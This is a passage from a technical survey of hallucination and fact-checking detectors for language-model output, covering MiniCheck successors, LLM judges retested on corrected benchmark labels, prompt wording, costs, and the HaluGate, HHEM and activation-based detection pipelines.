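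Splitting can help when a text implies its claims instead of stating them. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looks for factual errors in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A question such as "Did the authors test other models?" implies that they did not. GPT-5.5 turns each comment into explicit statements without reading the paper, and Jev checks each statement against the paper. The comment gets the score of its least supported statement.

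On reviews of language-technology papers, Jev alone had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. With the explicit statements, it reached 0.63, matching GPT-5.5 given the whole paper, at a quarter of the cost. The method costs less because only the cheap model processes the long document. In Tang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 had to process the document again for every fact. However, an AUROC of 0.63 is too low for flagging comments automatically.

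### How later small checkers changed the training

After 2024, developers of small checkers mostly kept using synthetic training data and tried to make the examples harder or better. A larger MiniCheck, Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, was trained on the same mixture of 21,000 ANLI and 14,000 synthetic examples. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic examples, and the company selected them with methods it has not published. Despite its name, the checker is built on InternLM2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. It accepts up to 32,000 tokens, so it can process most documents without splitting them. Commercial use requires a separate agreement.

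On a version of LLM-AggreFact that also includes RAGTruth, this model reached 77.4%, compared with 75.0% for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. Bespoke Labs attributes much of the improvement to the selection of examples, but it also used a much larger model, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Lei, Li and colleagues (*FactCG*, 2025) argued that MiniCheck's training claims were too simple. They counted how many linked facts from the source a checker has to combine to verify a claim. One fact was enough for 71% of MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples, compared with 43% to 51% of real model outputs in RAGTruth.

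Lei and colleagues at Microsoft therefore built examples from longer chains of relations. GPT-4o lists the relations between people, places and things in a document, and a program picks a chain of three or four. GPT-4o writes a claim that covers the whole chain, then deletes one of the relations from the document to make an unsupported example. The deletion determines the label, so no model has to judge whether the document supports the claim. They also made claims from question-answer pairs that require several facts, and added all of these examples to MiniCheck's training data.

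The best FactCG model, with about 400 million parameters, scored 77.2% on the extended benchmark, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o. But that result used a separate threshold for each dataset, tuned on labelled examples. With a threshold of 0.5 for every dataset, FactCG scored 75.6%, slightly below GPT-4o. A developer without labelled data should expect a score closer to the second.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether their checker, FactCG, combined facts. They took supported claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence and deleted enough evidence to make them unsupported. The best FactCG model then rejected only 45% of the claims it had accepted before, and the MiniCheck model of the same type rejected 38%. Both presumably accepted the rest because the remaining text looked similar enough.

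*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ClearCheck, an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on claims that combine facts from several documents. To build each claim, a language model took a fact from one Wikipedia article, asked a question about it and answered from another article. After several rounds, it combined the facts into one claim. To make unsupported examples, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed details in the claim. They added 25,200 such examples to 57,000 from ANLI and trained ClearCheck to answer either directly or after reasoning.

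The new examples raised the F1 score, averaged over both labels, from 75.6 with ANLI alone to 81.0 on HoVer, where claims draw on several Wikipedia articles, and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench, which includes tables and financial data. The score barely changed on claims from LLM-AggreFact, going from 80.8 to 81.1. Long chains in training seem to help mainly with claims that need them. Reasoning before answering did not make ClearCheck more accurate, but it let people see where a verdict came from.

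Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation before its verdict, and it scored 78.1% on the extended LLM-AggreFact. Without the explanations, the same model scored 57.5%. That gap probably overstates the value of reasoning, because a 355-million-parameter MiniCheck model had reached 73.1% on the same benchmark after learning from verdicts alone. The 57.5% score may reflect a poor training run.

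ThinknCheck's small lead over the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck does not come from a fair comparison either, because ThinknCheck was trained on the benchmark's development examples. Rao and colleagues also report a 15-point lead on scientific claims from SciFact, where MiniCheck scored exactly 50%, as a checker that always gives the same verdict would. But Seo and colleagues measured an F1 of 89.8 for the same MiniCheck model on 89 selected SciFact claims. The selection removed unclear claims, but that can hardly explain such a large difference, so the 50% may come from the way Rao and colleagues ran MiniCheck.

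## Large language models as judges, retested on corrected labels

Tests of checkers such as MiniCheck depend on human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. In 2025, Seo and colleagues rechecked 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. On the corrected set, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind four large language models used as judges with only a prompt.

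### What goes into a judge's prompt

A judge's prompt contains the source, the claim, and an instruction that defines support and lists the permitted verdicts. In Seo and colleagues' basic prompt, a claim was supported if the source stated or strongly implied it, and the verdicts were "Attributable", "Not Attributable" and "Contradictory". The prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step before giving a verdict. A developer can add worked examples, each with a source, a claim and a correct verdict.

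Every part adds tokens. The next table uses illustrative token counts and the October 2026 list price of OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, which Liu and colleagues give as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Part | Tokens per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 200 | $0.40 |
| Source | 1,000 | $2.00 |
| Claim | 50 | $0.10 |
| Verdict | 5 (output) | $0.05 |
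| Nine worked examples | 4,500 | $9.00 |
| Written reasoning | 300 (output) | $3.00 |

Asking a model for only a verdict costs $2.55 per thousand checks. Adding both examples and reasoning raises that to $14.55. The examples add more to the cost than the reasoning does, but many providers discount text that repeats at the start of every prompt. Reasoning adds more delay than the examples do. Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, reason before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask them to, and the provider charges for the reasoning tokens.

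### How the researchers found the wrong labels

Checking all 1,749 statements twice by hand, at about four minutes each, would have taken around 233 hours. Seo and colleagues used language models to narrow the search:

1. Llama 3.1 405B discarded statements that were too vague to check, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the candidates. A second filter removed statements that nearly copied the source.
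2. Four language models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each remaining statement. For 40% of the statements, at least one model's verdict differed from the human label.
3. GPT-4o mini assessed the reasoning behind those verdicts. It checked whether the reasoning covered every part of the statement, whether it fitted the verdict and whether each step was sound. The researchers kept the 344 statements that passed all three checks.
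4. Two researchers read the model's reasoning for each of the 344. If both found it correct and saw nothing debatable, they changed the label. If both found it wrong and saw nothing debatable, they kept the label. They classed the rest as ambiguous.

The researchers changed 117 labels, kept 68 and classed 159 statements as ambiguous. They put the ambiguous statements in a set called GrayFacts and the other 1,590 in ClearFacts.

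One ambiguous statement says that the betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet. According to the source, the company deleted the tweet and a spokesperson said, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Readers can disagree about whether that is an apology. Other cases depend on rounding, or on knowledge that the source leaves out, such as which phonetic symbol stands for the Spanish letter ñ.

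Most of the changes affected statements that the original annotators had marked as unsupported. Unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897. In one collection of news summaries, only 21 of the 47 unsupported statements remained. Under the old labels, a checker lost points for correctly accepting a statement that had been wrongly marked as unsupported.

### Whether the corrections favour language models

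Seo and colleagues scored checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. They used the original labels for the ambiguous statements. The table shows results for six of the nine checkers, all prompted without worked examples.

| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
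| Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

Scores on GrayFacts are far below chance. Random guessing would score about 50, but o1 scored 9.4, contradicting the original label on about nine statements in ten. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. The selection procedure is a simpler explanation, because a statement could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four language models had contradicted its label. Models similar to those four would contradict most of the same labels. MiniCheck contradicted fewer, so its score rose less when the researchers removed these statements.

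Before the corrections, o1 was 0.7 F1 points behind MiniCheck, and afterwards it was 4.2 points ahead. Removing the ambiguous statements accounts for about 2 points of that change and the changed labels for about 3, according to a rough calculation that treats F1 as if it were plain accuracy.

The changed labels may also favour language models. Nobody rechecked a wrong label if all four selectors agreed with it, so a checker that gave the right answer still lost a point. The reviewers read a model's argument against the label before deciding, and their guidelines encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. A fairer test would include a random sample of the statements on which the models and the labels agreed, and would use reviewers who had not read a model's reasoning. Seo and colleagues did not include such a sample because preliminary checks suggested that few of those statements had problems.

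As safeguards, the researchers left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, and they kept the original label in 68 cases despite a plausible argument against it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose developer made none of those four models, also ranked first on the original labels, 2.6 points ahead of MiniCheck. The corrections therefore didn't create all of the judges' lead, though they probably exaggerate it.

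### Worked examples and complex claims

The highest score in the study was 88.7, from o1 with nine worked examples in its prompt. Without examples, o1 scored 85.4. GPT-4o improved from 83.3 to 87.3 with examples, and scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine, so the choice of examples made little difference. Of the 12 language models tested, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with examples.

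Some of this gain may come from a stricter instruction. The basic prompt allowed claims that the source strongly implied, while the prompt with examples required the judge to reject any claim containing information missing from the source. Adding the stricter rule would cost a developer almost nothing, but Seo and colleagues did not test it without the examples.

MiniCheck's disadvantage is concentrated in complex claims. The paper's main table gives MiniCheck 82.0 and o1 with examples 85.4 on the ordinary model outputs in LLM-AggreFact. On CoverBench, which includes tables and financial data, the scores are 59.3 and 75.1. These figures are too low to fit the overall scores of 81.2 and 88.7. The figures in the paper's appendix do fit:

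| Statements from | MiniCheck, original labels | o1, original labels | MiniCheck, corrected | o1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 81.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| HoVer | 75.2 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 57.2 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 78.5 |

With either set of labels, o1 leads by 3 or 4 points on ordinary claims and by at least 16 on CoverBench, so its advantage on complex claims doesn't depend on how the researchers corrected the labels. CoverBench and HoVer make up a third of the corrected statements but account for nearly two-thirds of the overall gap. A developer who checks simple summaries would gain much less from a large judge than one who checks financial reports.

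In the 68 cases where the reviewers agreed with the label rather than the large judge, the judge had overlooked a detail of the statement in 47% and misread the evidence in 37%.

### What written reasoning costs a small checker

A judge's explanation helps a person find and fix an error, but writing it takes the judge more time. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to check a text sentence by sentence. The models quote the relevant evidence for each sentence and, if they find an error, name its type, explain the problem and propose a correction.

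To make training data, the researchers had language models write summaries that the source fully supported and then insert specific errors. One kind of error states a prediction as fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew". Another kind merges two sentences and attributes one person's actions to someone else. The training set has 15,660 examples.

The next table gives the average macro F1 on six of the benchmarks that Seo and colleagues corrected. The costs come from a separate test on 519 summaries.

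| Checker | Average F1 | Cost of 519 checks | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | $23.90 | $46 |
| o3 | 84.8 | $12.40 | $24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.7 | $12.70 | $24 |
| InFi-Checker (built on Qwen3-8B) | 83.7 | $4.40 | $8.50 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 81.4 | – | – |
| InFi-Checker (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 77.5 | $3.90 | $7.50 |

The six benchmarks contain only about 540 corrected statements, so the 2.2-point gap between GPT-5 and the better InFi-Checker could be due to chance. The benchmarks also leave out CoverBench and HoVer, where small checkers have the most trouble.

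GPT-5 cost about five to six times as much as the InFi-Checkers, whereas GPT-4 cost about 400 times as much as MiniCheck in 2024. Writing a full report on every sentence removed much of the small models' price advantage. The small models took 34 to 38 seconds per summary, and the large models took about 50.

The cost also depends on how the researchers ran the models. They priced graphics card time at $0.80 per hour, so $4.40 pays for 5.5 hours, or 38 seconds per summary. This matches the measured delay, so the card must have processed one summary at a time. A card can normally process many texts at once, which lowers the cost of each. FaithLens, another 8-billion-parameter checker that explains its verdicts, cost $0.10 for about 1,200 checks, roughly a hundredth as much per check. Its inputs and explanations were different, but a gap that large suggests that a small model can explain its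 verdicts cheaply.

Bai and colleagues argue that the detailed reports also make the checker more accurate. When they trained the Qwen model on the same texts with only the labels "hallucinated" and "no error", its average on the six benchmarks fell from 83.7 to about 70. That was lower than the untrained model's score, so the label-only training may have gone badly. MiniCheck, which was also trained only on labels, reached 81.4.

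On the 519 summaries, the better InFi-Checker identified the right error type, or the absence of errors, with a balanced accuracy of 92%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o with one worked example. The checker had a large advantage because the same procedure produced both its training data and these summaries. The test is more informative about false alarms. Without a worked example, GPT-5 accepted only 41% of the summaries labelled as free of errors, while GPT-4o accepted 85%. When people rechecked 20 of the summaries with that label, they found mistakes in two, which is too few to explain GPT-5's result. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on the six benchmarks, but it would have given a reviewer far more false alarms on these summaries.

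### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

A strict judge may define an error differently from its user. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this on 900 answers that three small models gave to general-knowledge questions. Each judge received the question, the answer and a short reference answer. One prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer. Another asked whether the answer was factually correct, and told the judge not to count information as an error just because the reference lacked it.

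Suppose the reference answer to the museum question is "1887" and the model replies "1887, in a former town hall". If the added detail is true, the answer fails the first test and passes the second. A human annotator labelled all 900 answers using the second test and found errors in 401. The error rates below combine the published counts for the three models.

| Judge | False alarms, "supported" prompt | Missed errors | False alarms, "correct" prompt | Missed errors |
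|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

GPT-5.4 took the word "supported" literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar verdicts under both prompts. A developer who tested only the first prompt would have thought GPT-5.4 was a terrible judge, although the two models were nearly equal under the second. The false alarms are errors only by the annotator's standard, and GPT-5.4's literal reading might be the right one for a contract.

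The second prompt was also longer and more structured, so Valjakka and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with a structured version of the first and a short version of the second. Only changing the definition made a difference. An even more detailed version of the second prompt did not consistently help. Developers can probably gain more by stating what counts as an error than by adding instructions.

Researchers also worry that a model will be lenient towards its own answers. Two of the small judges in this study, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, had each written a third of the answers. With the second prompt, Gemma missed 33% of the errors in its own answers, compared with 28% in Llama's and 40% in those of the third model, Mistral-7B. Llama missed 63% in its own, 51% in Gemma's and 76% in Mistral's. Neither was unusually lenient towards its own answers, but both were weak judges, and stronger ones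 might behave differently.

Judges' errors can affect published rankings of language models. Google's FACTS benchmarks use judges to score how factual a model's responses are. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared the judge for questions about images with human annotators. The judge detected 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but only 63% of the contradictions it flagged were real. A model's rank could therefore depend partly on which of its correct statements the judge rejects.

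### Accuracy and prices in late 2026

In the most recent comparison, by Liu and colleagues, the best decision models matched gpt-6-sol's balanced accuracy on answers with a source. The table below shows the results on 1,621 responses without a source, where the judge had to use its own knowledge to recognise false statements.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Cost per 1,000 checks | Average delay | Balanced accuracy |
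|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | $2.00 | $2.06 | 1.8 s | 81.6% |
| Perplexity Decider | $0.02 | $0.01 | 0.3 s | 78.9% |
| gpt-6-luna | $0.10 | $0.05 | 0.2 s | 77.8% |
| Jev | $0.042 | $0.03 | 0.3 s | 75.0% |

The large judge was only 2.7 points more accurate than Perplexity Decider and cost about 200 times as much. Its lead was larger at finding contradictions within one text (77.1% against 73.3%) and violations of the user's instructions (78.9% against 71.1%). Both tasks require comparing several parts of a text, so this pattern resembles MiniCheck's difficulties with complex claims.

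gpt-6-sol answered in about two seconds because the researchers asked for a verdict and probabilities without an explanation. The large models that Bai and colleagues tested took about 50 seconds to write sentence-by-sentence reports. Even without an explanation, output made up about half of gpt-6-sol's cost in the table. The token counts implied by the published costs suggest that it generated about 100 tokens per check.

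The confidence that gpt-6-sol reported was a poor guide to its mistakes. It reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A person who reviewed only the other 12% of verdicts would see just 31% of the errors.

### Judging without a source

Benchmarks with short questions or inserted errors may make judging look easier than it is in ordinary use. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* introduced AuthenHallu, a set of 800 questions and responses from real conversations between people and 25 language models in 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the responses, and in 60% of those about maths and numbers.

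Qwen3-32B, the best of six open models, detected 65% of the faulty responses with a precision of 63%, which implies a false positive rate of about 17%. Its F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging every response. Gemma 3 27B detected more of the faulty responses, 72%, but its precision was only 54%.

People had trouble with the task too. When one annotator's labels were scored against another's, treated as correct, the average F1 was 0.74, so a judge is unlikely to score much higher. The definition of a hallucination was also broad. About a third of the faulty responses conflicted with the user's request, and some of these just failed to answer the question. The largest judge had 70 billion parameters, and none of the judges could search for evidence, so a current frontier model with a search tool would probably do better.

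Search helps only if the evidence is available. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested language models as agents that look up court opinions to check legal citations. Most found over 80% of the citations to nonexistent cases, but none could reliably detect a wrong page number, because the page numbers for many cases are only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. GPT-5 caught the most errors, while an agent built on Claude Code raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 and had the best F1. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per task, about twice as many as the small model Qwen3-8B. The cost of this kind of judge depends on the number of steps as well as the price per token.

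A claim can also become separated from its source when several models work in sequence. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) set up four agents to write financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the filings. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. One changed Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent could then calculate a false increase, and the third could attribute it to supply problems.

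GPT-4o, judging without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the first agent, 60.4% after the second, 53.2% after the third and 50.9% after the fourth. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents rewrite them, but some errors may have dropped out of the text. In a second experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents, only 60.7% of the planted numbers remained in the final report. If the same share survived in the first experiment, GPT-4o may have flagged as many as 84% of the numbers that remained. Some of the missing numbers probably still affected the calculations, so their disappearance does not make the report correct. The researchers also don't report how many correct figures GPT-4o flagged, and a judge that flags most numbers would catch many planted ones.

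Stronger judges did better on the first agent's output, where Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of the errors. Wrong percentages were easier to find than wrong dollar amounts, because a false amount can be plausible for a large company. Reasoning cannot reliably correct such an amount without the filing.

The check needed no language model when it had reference figures from the filings. In the second experiment, a simple program compared the numbers in each agent's output with the reference figures and reported any mismatch to the next agent. It caught 75.4% of the planted errors right after the first agent, and only one of its 266 interventions rejected a correct figure. With these checks between the agents, 16.2% of the errors reached the final report, compared with 58.4% when the program ran only at the end. This shows the practical advantage of checking a figure before another agent builds on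 it, but it is weak evidence about whether errors are harder to find by the end, because the final check could not change the report.

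## HaluGate, a detector built to run before the answer is delivered

A judge that takes two seconds is fine for an overnight audit, but a check that runs before delivery adds its full running time to the user's wait. Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user can start reading almost at once. If a detector needs the finished answer, the user has to wait for the model to finish writing and the detector to finish checking. For a 300-token answer written at 50 tokens a second, that takes six seconds plus the detector's running time.

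A developer could check each sentence as soon as the model finishes it, but the detector would then have to process the source again for every sentence. Or the chatbot could show the answer immediately and add a warning at the end, but by then the user may already have believed the mistake.

In December 2025, the Semantic Router team at vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, published HaluGate, a detector meant to be fast enough for live use. Semantic Router is software that sends each user's request to a suitable model. HaluGate consists of three small classifiers and typically takes 76 milliseconds (ms). vLLM calls this negligible next to the 5 to 30 seconds a model needs to write an answer.

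That is fair if the user would have waited for the whole answer anyway. If the answer would otherwise be streamed, most of the added wait is for the model to finish writing. In vLLM's example configuration, HaluGate reports errors in the HTTP headers, which a server normally sends before the text, so the router would have to hold back the whole answer until the check finishes.

### How HaluGate checks an answer

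In vLLM's example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. The model calls a database, which returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres. The model then answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate handles the request as follows:

1. A classifier called the Sentinel, the gate that gives HaluGate its name, reads only the question and estimates whether it calls for factual checking. If not, the answer goes to the user unchecked.
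2. The router collects the source, which here is the database result. If there is no source, it labels the answer as unverified and stops.
3. A token classifier reads the source, question and answer together and marks the unsupported tokens. It joins neighbouring ones into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An entailment model compares each span with the source. It labels the span as contradicted or merely unsupported, or removes the flag if the source supports the span after all.
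5. Depending on the settings, the router blocks the answer, adds a warning, reports the result in the headers or only logs it.

The token classifier follows the design of *LettuceDetect* (2025), an open detector built on ModernBERT, a small model that processes text but does not generate it. The classifier scores each token of the answer in a single pass, so the answer doesn't have to be split into claims first, as it does for MiniCheck, which gives each claim one score. It then converts each raw score into a probability that the token is unsupported, using the same logistic function as the Amazon method.

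In the answer "The museum opened in 1889", the year might have a raw score of 2.5 and "opened" a score of −4, which convert to probabilities of 0.92 and 0.02. HaluGate's default threshold is 0.8, so it would mark only the year.

The entailment model receives the marked span without the rest of the sentence, which could cause mistakes. Suppose the source gives 1887 as the museum's opening year and 1889 as the town hall's, but the answer gives 1889 for the museum. The model might classify "1889" on its own as supported and remove a correct flag.

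vLLM reports these delays:

| Stage | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Collecting the source | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Token classifier | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Entailment model, per span | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Total | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The totals add the rows together, so they assume one marked span. The Eiffel Tower answer has two, so its total would be 94 ms if the model checks them one after the other. The totals must also be for short sources. For a source of 4,000 tokens, vLLM gives 125 ms for the token classifier alone, which brings the total to 156 ms. At 16,000 tokens, the classifier takes 365 ms and the total is about 400 ms.

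vLLM contrasts HaluGate with GPT-4 as a judge, which it says takes 2 to 5 seconds. The gap is smaller now, because the hosted decision models that researchers tested in late 2026 answered in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

### How much the gate saves

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, report that 40% to 60% of queries skip checking. If f is the share of queries that HaluGate checks, G, D and E are the costs of the gate, the token classifier and one entailment check, and k is the average number of marked spans, the average cost per query is:

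G + f × (D + k × E)

With vLLM's median delays and one span per answer, checking everything without a gate takes 64 ms for a short source (1 + 45 + 18). For a source of 4,000 tokens, it takes 144 ms. The gate changes the averages as follows:

| Share skipped | Average, short source | Saving | Average, 4,000 tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 ms | −19% | 156 ms | −8% |
| 40% | 50 ms | 21% | 98 ms | 32% |
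| 50% | 44 ms | 31% | 84 ms | 42% |
| 60% | 38 ms | 41% | 70 ms | 52% |

For short sources, the gate reduces total processing only if more than 19% of queries skip checking. Liu, Chen and colleagues put the saving at about 50% when half the queries skip checking, but that figure leaves out the gate's own processing. They argue that the gate adds little delay because it runs at the same time as the router's other classifiers. This is reasonable, but the gate still uses computing power.

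vLLM's original announcement is harder to follow. It says that about 35% of queries are non-factual and that skipping them gives an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%. If all checks cost about the same, skipping 35% of them cannot save more than 35%.

The true saving may also be smaller than the table shows. A request for a poem usually involves no database or document, so HaluGate would have nothing to compare the answer with and could skip it without a classifier. The classifier saves a check only when a non-factual request comes with a source. It also prevents false alarms on creative writing and lets the router warn about factual answers that have no source.

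The gate reduces the average wait, but a user whose answer is checked waits as long as they would without the gate, or 12 ms longer if the gate runs first.

### Questions that the gate wrongly skips

The gate is 96.4% accurate on validation data. According to its model card, llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, the developers trained the gate on 50,000 prompts. Half were factual prompts that needed checking, taken from question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA and HaluEval, and the rest came from collections of creative, coding and general instructions.

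If the gate wrongly skips a factual question, HaluGate never checks the answer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 questions are factual and the gate wrongly skips 3.6% of them. Then 18 answers go unchecked, and if 5% of answers are unsupported, about one of those 18 is unsupported. The gate would therefore cause few missed errors if real questions resembled the validation data.

The bigger risk is that the gate regularly skips requests for summaries. The model card lists summarisation among the tasks that need no check, because they typically require no outside facts. But a summary always has a source to compare it with, and unsupported content is common in summaries. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract might get an unchecked answer. The gate's training also put maths in the "no check" group.

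The gate also supports only English, and the example code passes it only the first 512 tokens of a prompt, so it could miss a question that follows a long pasted document. The code sends a question for checking only if the gate's estimated probability that it needs checking is at least 0.6. A question at 0.55 would skip the check, even though by the gate's estimate it is more likely than not to need one. llm-semantic-router advises developers in finance, healthcare and law to choose settings that check more.

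In a separate test, the gate correctly classified all 27 borderline prompts. With so few prompts, its true error rate on such cases could still be about 10%.

### The accuracy of the whole pipeline is unknown

The 96.4% figure does not measure how well HaluGate finds unsupported content. For that task, vLLM reports only an F1 score of 59% for the token classifier by itself. The classifier missed nearly half of the unsupported content, and a third of its flags were wrong. In June 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues wrote that accuracy tests of HaluGate on standard benchmarks were still in preparation.

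The token classifier's scores do set an upper limit on the F1 of the full pipeline, though. Its precision of 67% and F1 of 59% imply a recall of about 53%, which the entailment model can't raise because it can only remove flags. Even if the entailment model removed every false flag and no correct one, F1 would be only 2 × 1 × 0.53 / (1 + 0.53) = 0.69. vLLM nevertheless describes the token classifier as the part that provides recall.

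Detectors usually score better on whole answers than on tokens, because one marked token is enough to flag an answer. The same team later trained a token classifier that accepts up to 32,000 tokens. llm-semantic-router's *ModernBERT-base-32k Hallucination Detector* reports that the classifier's F1 on RAGTruth was 77% for whole answers and 54% for tokens. On texts of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, its F1 was 50%.

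vLLM also tried to replace the last two stages with a single classifier that marked each token and named the type of error. It reached an F1 of only 22%, which is why HaluGate has a separate entailment model. In 2026, KRLabsOrg, the group behind LettuceDetect, released a second version that marks spans, names the type of error and explains it in one pass. It has an F1 of 82% for whole answers on RAGTruth, and Semantic Router now includes it.

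### HHEM and evidence spread over several passages

Vectara, a company that sells search-based question answering, offers a fast detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). The classifier reads a source and an answer and returns a score from 0 (probably unsupported) to 1 (consistent with the source). Vectara reports in *HHEM 2.1* that the open version processes 2,000 tokens in less than 1.5 seconds on an Intel Xeon w7-3445, a workstation processor. The commercial version processes 4,096 tokens in 0.6 seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

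HHEM's accuracy depends heavily on the type of text. Zhang, Wang and Meng tested it on HaluEval in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025). On questions, its accuracy was 76.9%, slightly above that of KnowHalu, a method that breaks each question into smaller ones and looks up evidence for them. HHEM took 10 minutes and KnowHalu took 11 hours. But on summaries, HHEM's accuracy was only 55.8%, and it caught only 32% of the false ones. The correct sentences in a summary can raise its score enough that a false one is missed, as can happen when sentence scores are averaged. Zhang and colleagues caught more errors by scoring smaller segments and flagging a summary if any of them scored low. Vectara has since released HHEM-2.3 through its paid service, and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* describes it as significantly better than the open version.

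HHEM also performs poorly when the evidence is spread over several passages. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a question about the position once held by the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian, to which the answer is "Captain". One passage names Fabio Cannavaro as the manager, and another says that he was a captain. Neither passage scored above 0.115 when checked separately, but together they scored 0.842.

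Yang and Huang's system therefore groups related passages before checking them:

1. It splits the documents into short pieces and turns each into an embedding.
2. It links pieces whose embeddings are closer together than average, which produces a network.
3. It finds the shortest path between every two pieces and counts how many of these paths use each link.
4. Starting with the busiest link, it merges the linked pieces into groups of up to 1,024 tokens.
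5. HHEM scores how strongly each group supports the answer. The system averages these scores, giving more weight to groups that are relevant to the answer, and flags the answer if the average is 0.4 or less.

The researchers tested HaluGate on questions that require facts from two documents. They paired each question at random with either the right answer or a false one written by DeepSeek-V3, so guessing would score about 50%. They timed every detector on an RTX 4090 graphics card except GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet.

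| Detector | Parameters | Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 25 ms | 52.9% |
| AlignScore (large) | 0.4 billion | 42 ms | 50.9% |
| Yang and Huang, with HHEM | 0.5 billion | 85 ms | 82.4% |
| MiniCheck | about 1 billion | 165 ms | 80.6% |
| Yang and Huang, with MiniCheck | 1.5 billion | 165 ms | 85.6% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 280 ms | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | not public | 520 ms | 81.2% |

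Grouping was worth the extra time on this test. Without it, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 82.7% to 63.1%, while the delay fell only from 85 to 67 ms. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B reached 67.4% when it was allowed to reason, 15 points below HaluGate. Yang and Huang report a larger lead, saying their system beats every detector with under a billion parameters by more than 30%.

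The system did much worse on other data. Its accuracy on HaluEval was 58.1%. On RAGTruth, its F1 was 86% for questions and 74% for summaries, but only 41% for business descriptions written from structured data. Flagging every one of those descriptions would score 78%. The researchers think embeddings are poor at linking the entries in a table. This system is therefore worth considering for questions that draw on several documents, but not for reports generated from a database.

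Before checking an answer, the system filters out sentences that look like opinions or questions. This filter can miss errors in the same way as HaluGate's gate. In a test on 1,000 sentences, it kept 82% of the factual ones, so the other 18% would go unchecked.

### Detectors trained on a reader model's activations

Some detectors described earlier use the internal activations of the model that wrote the answer, which users of closed models cannot see. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) instead have a small open model read the source, the question and the finished answer, and train a detector on that model's activations. The method can therefore be used on answers from any model.

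The most useful features measure the reader's attention, which determines how much each token draws on every earlier token. For answer token i, the average share of attention that goes to the source is:

τᵢ = (1 / (L × H)) × Σ αᵢₜ

Here αᵢₜ is the attention from token i to source token t. The sum runs over all source tokens and all H attention heads in each of the L layers. A τ of 0.6 means the source receives 60% of the token's attention on average. A low value can be a sign that the source contains nothing relevant to that token. The detector also uses the lowest τ in the answer, how much τ varies and whether it falls towards the end.

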